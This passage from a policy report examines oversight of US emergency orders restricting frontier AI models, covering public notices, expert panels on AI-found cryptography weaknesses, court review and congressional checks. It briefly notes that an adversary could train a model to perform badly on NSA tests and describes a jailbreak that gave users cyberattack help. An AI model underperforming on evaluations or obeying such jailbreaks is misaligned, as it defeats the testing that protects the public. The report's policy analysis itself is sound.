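De Mooy would let a developer release its model if the review period ended without a decision. Officials who wanted more time would have to invoke a specific legal power and state their basis. This might force a hurried decision when testers find something alarming on the last day, but officials could then use an emergency power meant for that situation. The rule would prevent officials from delaying a release indefinitely by not finishing the tests.

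On the fifth question, De Mooy asks for annual figures on reviews and their outcomes, unclassified summaries for Congress, and prompt public notice of any restriction. Officials who failed to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the program unless Congress renewed it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the center's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either, so this gap existed before the executive order.

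### The case for secrecy

The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret, TechRadar reported. The best reason is that publication can help attackers. An adversary who knew which tests the NSA runs could train a model to do badly on them, or learn which attacks the agency cannot yet detect. Publishing a jailbreak is also dangerous while it still works.

This argument is a strong reason to withhold the tests and the jailbreak but a weak reason to withhold the notice. Outsiders cannot use a jailbreak against a model that its developer has taken offline, but the same method may work on other models, which is a good reason to withhold it until other developers have checked. That risk does not justify withholding the law that officials relied on or the date when they will review the order, and it does not explain why the criteria for selecting trusted partners are secret.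 Publishing the partners' names could point hackers to organizations that hold a powerful tool, but a criterion such as "operates a regional power grid" would reveal very little.

Secrecy can also protect sources. If officials had learned from an informant that a group linked to China was using Mythos, the group might have realized from even a vague announcement that it was being watched. Officials could properly have left the group's use of Mythos out of a notice, but they should still have disclosed that the order had a further, classified reason. Otherwise people would have judged the order by the jailbreak alone.

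The fear of panic is the weakest part of the case for silence. Sociologists have studied fires, floods and bombings since the 1950s and generally found that mass panic is rare. In June, silence did not hide the shutdown and left users with competing accounts from unnamed sources. A more realistic worry is that a badly worded notice could lead businesses to drop safe products from the same developer. Naming the affected models and the kind of danger would reduce that risk.

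Leicht thinks the national security risks are real, but points to a harm from secrecy that builds up over time. When the important information becomes classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to make decisions, and outsiders struggle to show otherwise. Each decision to withhold something may be reasonable, yet together they can leave nobody outside those agencies able to notice a mistake.

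### Does admitting doubt lower trust?

Officials may also worry that people will trust them less if they admit that their evidence is uncertain. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments on this question, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Participants read factual claims on subjects such as global warming and immigration, and some were also told, in numbers or in words, how uncertain the figures were. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

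*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that error ranges and probabilities had either no effect or a positive effect on readers, while reports of disagreement among experts often had a negative effect. This is a problem for emergency orders, since officials may disagree about whether the evidence is good enough. Publishing a range for how often a jailbreak works would probably reduce trust in the government only slightly. Saying that two agencies disagree might reduce it more, but that would not justify hiding the disagreement from Congress or a court.

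Vaccine research comes closer to an emergency. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues report experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Participants who read frank information about a vaccine's drawbacks became less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make participants more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Health officials face a trade-off because they need people to accept the vaccine. A department that shuts down a model has less to lose by being frank, because the order binds the developer whether or not the public is persuaded.

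John Kerr and colleagues (2022) compared persuasive messages with balanced ones in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*. British participants found a balanced message about COVID-19 vaccines as trustworthy as a persuasive one, and a balanced message about nuclear power more trustworthy. Balanced messages had the advantage most consistently among people who started out neutral or opposed. A government most needs to reach such people after it withdraws a popular product.

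None of these experiments involved a government that had just taken away something the participants used, and people may be less forgiving in that situation. The studies also measured trust soon after people read a message, not months later when the facts had come out. They support the modest conclusion that officials can give ranges and admit gaps without expecting trust to collapse.

Officials should give numerical ranges alongside terms such as "likely". *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu et al., 2014) reports how people in 24 countries understood the terms that climate scientists use for probability. Readers tended to think "very likely" meant a lower probability, and "very unlikely" a higher one, than the scientists intended. Printing the numerical range beside the term narrowed the gap. US intelligence analysts already have a standard scale,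 on which "likely" means 55% to 80%, so the government would not have to invent one.

### A model notice for June 2026

The notice below is an illustration based on the government's version of events and press reports about the order. The confidence levels, the test for restoration, the congressional briefing and all dates after June 12 are invented.

| Text of the notice | What a reader could check |
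|---|---|
| On June 12, 2026, the Secretary of Commerce barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without a license. | Whether an order exists, who answers for it, and which models it covers |
| The Secretary acted under export rules on military-intelligence uses and the 2018 act's power over emerging technology. | Whether those provisions apply to the use of a model over the internet |
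| A jailbreak appears to let Fable 5 users get help with cyberattacks. A second reason, concerning access to Mythos 5, is classified. We have briefed congressional leaders on it. | Whether the reasons fit both models, and whether Congress received the rest |
| A company with a commercial interest reported the jailbreak, and the NSA reproduced it. It is very likely (80–95%) that it works reliably. We have not yet compared the results with other public models. | Where the evidence came from, and which test is missing; outside experts could start on the comparison themselves |
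| The order covers foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's staff. Other users may also lose access, because Anthropic cannot verify nationality in real time. | Whether the order is broader than the danger requires |
| We will lift the restriction on Fable 5 when new safeguards block the jailbreak in at least 99% of CAISI's tests. | Whether the restriction ended because of a repair or for some other reason |
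| The order expires on June 26 unless we publish reasons for renewing it. We will publish the technical details by September 10. | Whether officials kept to their own timetable |

Officials would have known most of this when they sent the letter, and the notice is short enough to write in an hour. Writing it might also have improved the order, since officials might have narrowed the ban once they had to state that it included Anthropic's foreign staff. The notice would have shown from the first evening that a comparison with other models was missing.

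Officials would be most reluctant to write the line on confidence, because a developer's lawyers could quote it in court. The department might therefore make every notice as vague as possible. Legislators could discourage this by letting officials revise a confidence level without penalty as new test results come in, and by requiring each line to contain a fact specific to the case rather than just a phrase like "national security authorities".

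## Getting independent advice during an emergency

An official who has to describe an outcome as "very likely" in a public notice needs someone to explain the test results. An independent adviser interprets the evidence, points out what is missing and sets out the options with their likely drawbacks. An accountable official then decides. If the adviser decided instead, voters could not remove the person responsible for the result. An official who claims only to be following the experts similarly avoids responsibility.

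Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would consult an Under Secretary, who may know a great deal but, as the Secretary's appointee, has an obvious reason not to say that the case for an order is weak. Outside experts are freer to say so if they can see the evidence. In November and December 2026, outside cryptographers publicly assessed one set of AI discoveries, but a more worrying set stayed secret.

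### Fourteen days with Anthropic's lattice results

Much of the internet's security depends on RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break, so governments are moving to post-quantum replacements. The leading ones rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, in which certain points are extremely hard to find. Two US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use structured lattices. The extra structure makes them efficient but might also help an attacker.

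On November 16, Anthropic privately gave results found by an internal model to several cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose existence was not yet public. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out on November 30, the same day as the results. The most prominent result was a quantum algorithm that attacks some structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time, so the computation an attack needs grows much more slowly with the size of the lattice than experts had believed.

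An official reading the formula alone could easily have panicked. In the simplest case, the number of steps in the attack grows roughly as n^(log n), where n is the size of each structured piece. Both standards use n = 256. Since the base-2 logarithm of 256 is 8, the formula gives 256^8, or 2^64, which is within reach of large conventional computers. But the formula leaves out a multiplier in the exponent. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of the standards. The standards also gain security by adding pieces of the same size, so the attack's main advantage does not directly apply to them.

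CIRG concluded that the attack would take vastly more computation than known attacks, which are already impractical. It expected improvements to the attack soon and could not tell whether they would ever threaten the standards. It recommended continuing the transition to post-quantum systems, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and designing software so that a broken scheme is easy to replace. An official could act on this advice without understanding the mathematics. But CIRG took Anthropic's word for part of it, including the company's statement that it had found no better attack using ordinary computers.

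The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is responsible for the standards, responded on December 3. It said it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards, but it urged organizations to switch to them faster (NIST, 2026).

### Who convened and paid the reviewers

The public first heard of CIRG when Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee, pointed people to its website in a post on X. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that Weis then clarified that the group was independent and that he had not meant the post as an announcement. The website did not explain how the group chose incidents to review, how it would publish its findings or whether it had any formal authority.

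CIRG lists 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. It doesn't name a convener or funder, and nobody seems to have disclosed either elsewhere. Most members work at universities, but some also list companies, including IBM, Duality Technologies and a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. Other conflicts may be more relevant than ties to Anthropic. For example, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so he knows them extremely well but also has a professional stake in their continued use. The assessment includes no individual signatures, votes or dissents.

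These gaps did little harm in this case, because Anthropic published the papers and any specialist could check CIRG's conclusions. They would matter far more if the evidence were secret, since the public could judge the conclusions only by the panel's reputation.

The timing also caused trouble. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) points out that the appearance of a group formed to give measured guidance fed the rumors of a catastrophe, and concludes that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. That is reasonable advice for a company with unchecked results, but a government could avoid much of the problem by naming its advisers during a quiet period, when the announcement wouldn't suggest a crisis.

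### The discoveries that stayed secret

On December 2, three US bodies, including the NSA, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat." A separate NSA notice on the same day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both statements could be true, because a weakness that takes years to exploit does not endanger today's card payments but may well endanger a diplomatic cable that must stay secret for decades. An adviser whom officials allowed to speak could have explained this to the public.

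*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects people's guesses about what the NSA's guidance meant. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred that someone may have found a non-quantum attack on common elliptic curves. The chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. A former NSA official thought that people were reading too much into the advisories. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) calls the guidance "not very clear" and directs readers to outside experts who had tried to interpret it.

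Soghoian, a cybersecurity researcher, understands that the experts who do know have promised secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. He also notes that NIST's stated confidence seems to cover only the published lattice work. He wants officials to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and he wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government. The NSA has a conflict of interest as real as a shareholding, because it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American systems, and can lose a useful means of attack whenever someone fixes a weakness.

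In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They wrote that the weaknesses had always existed, did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers, but they did not name any algorithm. The companies had consulted the government on what to disclose and when, had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods.

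The statement did not mention a pause in research. Two days earlier, The New York Times had reported that the NSA asked both companies for one. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources who said Google had paused as well. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports a request but is unsure whether every company complied. The NSA has since disputed these reports and denied that it is slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

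If the reports are right, the government stopped a line of research at three companies without a public order, and no independent expert has publicly assessed whether the evidence justified it. VandeHei describes a wider pattern in which the NSA quietly examines and sometimes delays unreleased models, "like a secret regulatory regime." He approves of the agency's work on encryption and considers it the only federal agency with the technical skill for the job. But an agency's advice is not independent if it also asks for the restriction and no other agency can understand the evidence.

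### Goldwasser's objection to slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that companies should disclose dangerous findings carefully and coordinate with security agencies. But she objects to slowing the research itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). People trust a cipher because many skilled attackers have failed to break it, so they have less reason to trust it if fewer try. She also doubts that anyone can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few laboratories.

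One objection is that China could steal the companies' work, a fear that VandeHei attributes to some intelligence officials. Careful disclosure does not fully answer this objection, because spies can steal unpublished results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also said publicly that the government should decide who sees such work.

A pause helps more when competitors are further behind. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months of work and mentioned estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days. If those estimates are right, a long pause would use up most of the lead that gives defenders time to make repairs. If theft is the main danger, better security at the companies might achieve more than a pause. Independent advisers could have given whoever made the decision estimates of both the lead and the risk of theft.

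### Bodies that now advise on AI

| Body | Who chooses the members | Task | Weakness in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRG | Not disclosed | Reviews advances in breaking cryptography and advises on disclosure | Depends on companies or officials to share evidence |
| California's four experts | The state government | Advised on recommendations for state AI law | Had a drafting job with a fixed deadline |
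| US President's science council | The President | Will report on AI risks | Has a broad study to write, not a live case to judge |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Advises regulators and can alert them to a dangerous model | The Commission does not have to act on an alert |

California's experts came closest to designing an emergency power. *Newsom Orders Formation of State AI Panel to Study 'Kill Switch' Options* (Ruskin, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom's September order gave officials and outside experts until November 16 to suggest changes to state law. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) names the four experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer and early product leader at Google and Twitter; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies AI alignment; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director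 of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised the US AI Safety Institute. They had less than eight weeks, and their experience suits them to writing rules. In an emergency, the state would also need people who could rerun a jailbreak test.

In October a White House task force on AI commissioned a risk report from the President's council of science advisers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) lists the report's three subjects: the security of computer systems and essential infrastructure, biological threats and other technology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and what the task force calls "model control and accountability." The task force has until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The January 2025 order that set up the council lets the President appoint up to 24 members,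 including people from industry, and makes two of the President's advisers its chairs. Such a council can describe long-term risks well enough, but it is too close to the President to check a presidential decision.

Of the four bodies, only the EU's scientific panel has legal power to raise an alarm. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model, which could lead to a request under Article 93 to restrict or withdraw it. The panel can also ask the Commission to seek information from the developer. Its members must be independent of every AI provider and publicly declare their interests.

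The panel's power to issue alerts matters most when officials would rather not investigate a danger. If the panel could only answer officials' questions, it could not warn about dangers they had ignored. The AI Act could go further by requiring the Commission to explain publicly, within a set time, any decision not to act on an alert.

### SAGE, the bird flu papers and mpox

Earlier advisory panels have had problems with secrecy, framing and disagreement. The UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, or SAGE, first met about Covid-19 in January 2020. Ministers announced a national lockdown on March 23 and repeatedly told the public that they were following the science. But the government did not publish a list of SAGE's members until May 4 or release the first minutes until May 29. Officials defended the secrecy as protection against threats and lobbying. Before the minutes were released,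 The Guardian revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had attended meetings, and the public had no record to help them judge whether his presence had influenced the advice.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, found that the advisers who helped the country prepare for a pandemic had too little freedom to dissent and were prone to "groupthink." Its second major report, in November 2025, found that the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) gave good, fast scientific advice during the crisis, but that ministers had not given the group clear objectives. The inquiry recommended recruiting experts openly and publishing technical advice and minutes as early as possible, with exceptions for reasons such as national security.

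The finding about objectives applies directly to AI. Experts on a panel could answer a question such as "Does this jailbreak let a beginner do something they could not do with GPT-5.5, and would a two-week suspension prevent it?" The question "Is this model dangerous?" is a poor one for a panel, because every frontier model is dangerous to some degree.

In late 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity unanimously recommended that two scientific journals withhold key details of experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. It publicly reversed that advice in March 2012, after reviewing revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to support publishing the paper by Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group and 12 to 6 to support publishing the one by Ron Fouchier's. The reversal may have been sound, since the board had new data by then and had received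 a classified briefing, but it also shows that a unanimous panel can be wrong, or at least lack relevant facts.

Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, argued in a letter to the National Institutes of Health that officials had chosen the second meeting's agenda and speakers to produce the outcome it reached. The institutes had funded the research and also provided staff support to the board. A department defending an emergency order would face a similar temptation to steer a review, so a panel should choose its own witnesses and always hear from the developer. The published vote at least let outsiders see that the Fouchier decision was contested.

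In July 2022 the World Health Organization's emergency committee could not agree on whether the spread of mpox was an international emergency. Nine members opposed declaring one and six supported it, according to Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the organization's director-general. Tedros declared an emergency two days after the committee met. It was the first time a director-general had done so without the committee's backing. The organization published the arguments on both sides.

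A panel can still be useful when a leader overrules it. The international rules give the decision to the director-general, who must consider the committee's advice but is not bound by it. Everyone knew who had decided, what the advisers thought and why the director-general decided otherwise. Pressing the committee for a consensus would have hidden all of this. A panel advising on an AI emergency order should likewise report any split, with a few sentences from each side, and should not have to keep voting until it agrees.

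### Appointment, clearance, speed and a duty to answer

An official who can pick advisers after an alarm can pick ones who will agree. A standing roster of advisers would prevent most of this if someone outside the department issuing the emergency orders, such as the head of a national academy of sciences, appointed them for fixed terms. The advisers also need protection from dismissal before their terms end. In 2009 the UK home secretary dismissed David Nutt as chair of the government's drugs advisory council after Nutt publicly criticized government policy on cannabis, and other members resigned in protest.

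Officials should arrange security clearances in advance, since a background check can take months. Requiring clearance for every adviser would also exclude good people. At least five of CIRG's members list only institutions outside the United States, and one of Reuters' sources warned that the NSA's reported proposals could lead the government to classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and bar them from seeing it. CIRG's members reviewed Anthropic's unpublished results, and there is no public sign that they needed clearances. Rumors of a breakthrough had reached the press within ten days, though nobody has shown that they came from a reviewer. A confidentiality agreement may be enough for a company's technical results. Officials could reserve formal clearance for intelligence sources and have one or two cleared advisers tell the rest how much the secret material changes the assessment.

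CIRG took two weeks, which was quick for difficult mathematics but too slow for a first decision. In June, Lutnick's order came a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. A panel that started work on June 12 and took as long as CIRG would have reported on June 26, the day Lutnick began restoring access to Mythos 5. Advice could come in two stages. One or two advisers on call would give an oral opinion within hours, and an official would write it down before signing the order. A larger panel would then deliver a written opinion within about a week, in time for a quick first hearing, which the FRONTIER Act lacks. If even a phone call would take too long, the official could act first and call the advisers afterwards.

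The official should then have to answer in writing, accepting the advice or giving reasons for rejecting it. US law already places a similar duty on the Secretary of Transportation, who must respond formally to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board within 90 days. Advice on an emergency order would need an answer within days. A court or a congressional committee could then compare the advice with the reply. Officials should publish both together, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

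Advisers who expect their advice to be published may write more cautiously or avoid writing anything down, and some may face harassment. Publishing the panel's arguments and vote without attributing each view to a person would reduce both problems. But it would also make it harder to see whether members with a particular tie voted together, so an inspector general should hold the full record.

### Experts with ties to developers

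The most serious practical objection to an independent panel is that almost nobody could serve on it. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, own shares in one, or rely on one for computing power and research access. Even the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in used OpenAI's models free of charge. A rule that excluded everyone with ties to a developer could leave officials with advisers who had never tested a frontier model.

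Ties differ in strength, though. Someone who works for the developer, owns its shares or works for a direct rival should not advise on an order against that developer. Someone who left two years ago, or who once received free computing time, could advise after disclosing the tie. Federal law sets a similar rule for the US National Academies. They must try to avoid appointing anyone with a relevant conflict of interest, and may appoint such a person only if the conflict is unavoidable and they disclose it promptly and publicly. Goldwasser's article sets a good example by disclosing in a note at the top that Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products.

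People with disqualifying ties can still help as witnesses. An Anthropic engineer could explain how a classifier works, answer questions and leave before the panel discusses what to recommend. The panel should not assume that adding an expert from a rival company cancels out the bias, because both companies may want a narrower emergency power even if they disagree about whose model is safer.

Much of the work also doesn't require a specialist in frontier AI. A statistician who has never worked on AI can tell whether 20 trials are enough to show that a jailbreak is reliable, and a hospital's security manager can judge how long a software repair would take. For questions that only a frontier specialist can answer, a government could employ a few specialists and bar them from working for a developer for a year after they leave. Their salaries could perhaps come from the same levy on large developers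 that would pay for emergency evaluations. Some of the best people would refuse because public salaries can't match what the companies pay, but the roster needs only a few specialists.

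## Review by courts, legislatures and investigators

Advisers can warn that the case for an emergency order is weak, but they cannot overturn it, as a court can. A legislature can demand documents, withhold money or change the law, and an investigator can establish facts that officials and developers would prefer not to disclose. No court, legislature or investigator publicly assessed Lutnick's June order during the 18 days it was in force.

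### Suing over an export order

People usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The Act requires agencies to consult the public on most new rules and lets courts set aside arbitrary or unlawful decisions. Judges look at the evidence the agency had when it decided, so the agency must hand over that evidence.

The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the June order, from the 1946 law's sections on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. The exemption does not cover civil penalties, which the Commerce Department can impose only after a formal hearing. A developer may therefore get a hearing only by defying an export order, which also risks prosecution.

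The exemption makes sense for many export decisions. The government may block a chip sale to one Chinese buyer because of secret intelligence, and a lawsuit could delay the decision until the chips had shipped. The exemption is much harder to justify for an order that takes a product away from the American public.

A developer could still argue that officials violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside the powers Congress gave them. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared the second argument to a "Hail Mary pass," a long throw in American football that rarely succeeds. Anthropic could have argued that using a model over the internet is not an export, but it would have had to show that the government's reading of the law was plainly wrong, not just doubtful.

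Lutnick lifted the controls a week after the startup Legion sued over them, and courts normally dismiss cases about orders that are no longer in force. But in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that taking a man off the No Fly List ended his lawsuit, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on. Anthropic could make a similar argument, since Lutnick expressly kept the power to reimpose the June controls. However, a company has little reason to sue when it has just got its product back and needs officials' goodwill for the next release.

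The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would restore ordinary court review, but only for final orders. It would send every case to the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. Filing a suit would not pause the order. An order as short-lived as Lutnick's, withdrawn before it became final, would probably escape review. Congress could close this gap by letting the court review provisional orders within days and continue a case after the order has ended.

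### What *Ralls* requires

In 2012 Ralls Corporation, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS, reviews such purchases for security risks. It told Ralls to stop building, and President Obama then ordered the company to sell. Neither showed Ralls the evidence, and the law barred courts from reviewing the President's decision.

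In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Ralls, holding that the bar on judicial review protected the President's decision but not the procedure that led to it. Constitutional due process required the government to tell the company what action it was taking, show it the unclassified evidence and give it a chance to respond. The court did not give Ralls any right to classified evidence or decide whether the wind farms were a threat.

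A developer could use *Ralls* even against an export order. It owns its model and has contracts to supply it, so it probably has a property interest that due process protects. In June, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. If officials relied on Amazon's report and it was unclassified, *Ralls* suggests that they should have given Anthropic a copy and considered its tests of other models.

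The *Ralls* ruling has limits. Officials could classify the most important technical evidence, including the results of an NSA test. The ruling also came nearly 22 months after Obama's order. In an emergency, courts often let the government act first if it hears the owner promptly afterwards. A developer could therefore insist on a chance to respond, but not necessarily before the shutdown.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act gives the developer broader access to evidence. The developer has a right to see everything the Secretary relied on, with no stated exception for classified material. A department with an informant to protect would almost certainly resist disclosing such material, so Congress should set out a procedure for secret evidence in advance.

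### Contesting secret evidence

A developer can usually see the details of a jailbreak even when the public can't, because it needs them to repair the model. A judge can close the courtroom and order both sides to keep the file confidential, as judges already do with trade secrets. Intelligence is harder to handle, because officials who suspect that a group linked to China is using a model may not want even the developer to learn where their information came from.

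Cleared counsel are lawyers who work for the affected party and hold security clearances. In the Guantánamo Bay detention cases, such lawyers read classified evidence at a secure site but could not discuss it with their clients. The federal appeals court for the western states went further than *Ralls* in a 2011 ruling on an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen. It held that the Treasury should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary of the evidence or letting a cleared lawyer see it. That court covers California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, but Section 8 would send their cases to Washington, D.C.

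The UK and Canada appoint special advocates to protect the interests of someone who cannot see the evidence. A special advocate reads the secret file, questions government witnesses in a closed hearing and argues for more disclosure. After reading the file, the advocate generally needs permission to speak to the person they represent. In 2009 the UK's highest court ruled that terrorism suspects under strict control orders must still learn enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions.

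Both methods have a weakness that could be particularly serious in a technical dispute. A lawyer might read that a server log proves a Chinese group had access but be unable to ask the developer's engineers whether an ordinary fault could have produced the same log. An expert with a security clearance could help. The judge could also require a summary specific enough for the engineers to respond to, perhaps with the date and the type of account.

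Courts may be able to decide some cases without the secret evidence. When TikTok challenged a law that required its Chinese owner to sell it, the government filed classified material. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 on the public record alone, 30 days after agreeing to hear the case. A judge reviewing an AI order could also start with the public evidence and open the classified file only if that was not enough.

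### Who else could sue

A developer may settle with the government even if the order was unlawful, so it matters whether anyone else can sue. A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury that the order caused and that a ruling could remedy. A business that had built its product on the model, as Legion had, could probably show this, and so could a foreign employee whom the order locked out of work. A state agency that lost a tool it was using might also qualify, but a citizen whose only complaint was that the order was unwise would not.

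Users could bring a free-speech claim. The Supreme Court has recognized a right to receive information since 1965, when it struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Courts have not settled how far that right covers a model's answers. The government would argue that it was restricting a hacking tool rather than an opinion.

Just Security explains that "is informed" letters are normally private, which makes these suits harder. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. The bill gives only the developer a right to a hearing and an express right to sue over a restriction that bypasses Section 8. Customers might be able to challenge a final order under ordinary administrative law, but Congress should state clearly that they can.

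### Congress and the National Emergencies Act

Congress can question officials much more widely than a court can. Its committees can issue subpoenas, hold closed hearings and ask whether an order was wise as well as lawful. But the majority controls most subpoenas and may not want to embarrass a president from its own party. In June, four House members set Lutnick a deadline and received no public reply. Kessler testified on July 15, two weeks after Anthropic had restored access.

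Legislators can write checks into an emergency power in advance by requiring officials to notify them, giving themselves a vote on renewal, or making the power expire automatically.

Section 8's three-day notice to Congress would include the order, its preliminary basis and any technical assessment, with a classified annex if necessary. It would go to the House and Senate committees responsible for commerce and the judiciary, but not to the intelligence committees or the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which questioned Kessler. Members could ask questions once notified, but their objections would not end an order.

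The National Emergencies Act of 1976 shows what can go wrong with renewal. A national emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Congress is also supposed to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency. At first the two chambers could end one without the president's agreement. After the Supreme Court struck down this kind of legislative veto in 1983, Congress changed the law to require a joint resolution. The president can veto that resolution, so Congress now usually needs two-thirds of both chambers to end an emergency over the president's objection.

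By early 2026, presidents had declared about 90 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act, and about 50 were still in force. Congress had ended only one of them by law, the Covid-19 emergency, in April 2023, a month before President Biden planned to let it expire. An emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force 46 years later.

The six-monthly reviews did not work either. Congress held no vote on ending an emergency until 2019, when it voted twice to end the one President Trump had declared to fund a border wall. Trump vetoed both resolutions. In 2025 the Senate voted to end the emergency behind tariffs on Canada, but House leaders adopted a rule that stopped days from counting toward the deadline for a vote. The Supreme Court ended the tariffs in February 2026 by ruling that the law the president had used did not authorize them.

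These figures somewhat understate Congress's power, because most of the long-running emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments, terrorists or criminals that many members want to continue. But the act shows that a renewal rule restrains a president very little when the president can renew alone and Congress needs a supermajority to object.

Section 8 would be stricter, because each 90-day renewal needs a new written finding that a developer can challenge in court. But the Secretary who issued the order would also decide whether to renew it. A stronger rule would end the order unless Congress voted to continue it.

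In France, only parliament can extend a state of emergency beyond 12 days. Parliament extended the state of emergency declared after the Paris attacks of November 2015 six times. It ended nearly two years after the attacks, once legislators had moved several of its powers into ordinary law. Automatic expiry forced a public debate each time, but legislators never refused an extension.

For a frontier model, Congress could let the Secretary renew a final order once and require a vote after that. Under the bill's time limits, the vote would be due after at most 225 days, which should leave time for hearings. If Congress deadlocked, the order would lapse and a harmful model could be released. To prevent that, a court could extend the order for short periods if the government proved that the danger remained.

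### Two safety boards

Courts and legislatures have to rely heavily on what the parties tell them, but an investigative board can send its own specialists to find out what happened. The United States has tried two quite different kinds of board.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. Congress created it in 1967 and made it fully independent of the Transportation Department in the 1970s. The board can subpoena records and witnesses, and it often publishes preliminary facts within about a month, though a final report on a major accident usually takes a year or more. It cannot fine anyone, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to hide mistakes from investigators. The board also examines government failures and frequently criticizes the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates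 airlines.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members came from government and private companies, began work in 2022 without a statute establishing it or the power to issue subpoenas. In 2024 it found that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into officials' email, and it called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft had cooperated voluntarily, but a less willing company could have refused. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dissolved the board by memo while the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telephone companies.

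| | National Transportation Safety Board | Cyber Safety Review Board | Commerce Department under the July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Executive order | Act of Congress, if passed |
| Power to obtain evidence | Subpoenas and access to accident sites | Voluntary cooperation | Can order assessments of the very largest developers; no general subpoena power |
| Publication | Evidence files, findings and recommendations | Three reports before it closed | Redacted assessment reports; anonymized incident summaries for Congress |
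| Durability | Congress would have to abolish it | Officials closed it in its third year | Depends on Congress |

The transportation board is protected by statute, but its members are less secure. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials, so a president may be able to replace members whose findings are unwelcome. An AI board would face the same risk. Congress could reduce it by requiring the board to publish its evidence, so that new members could not easily hide inconvenient facts.

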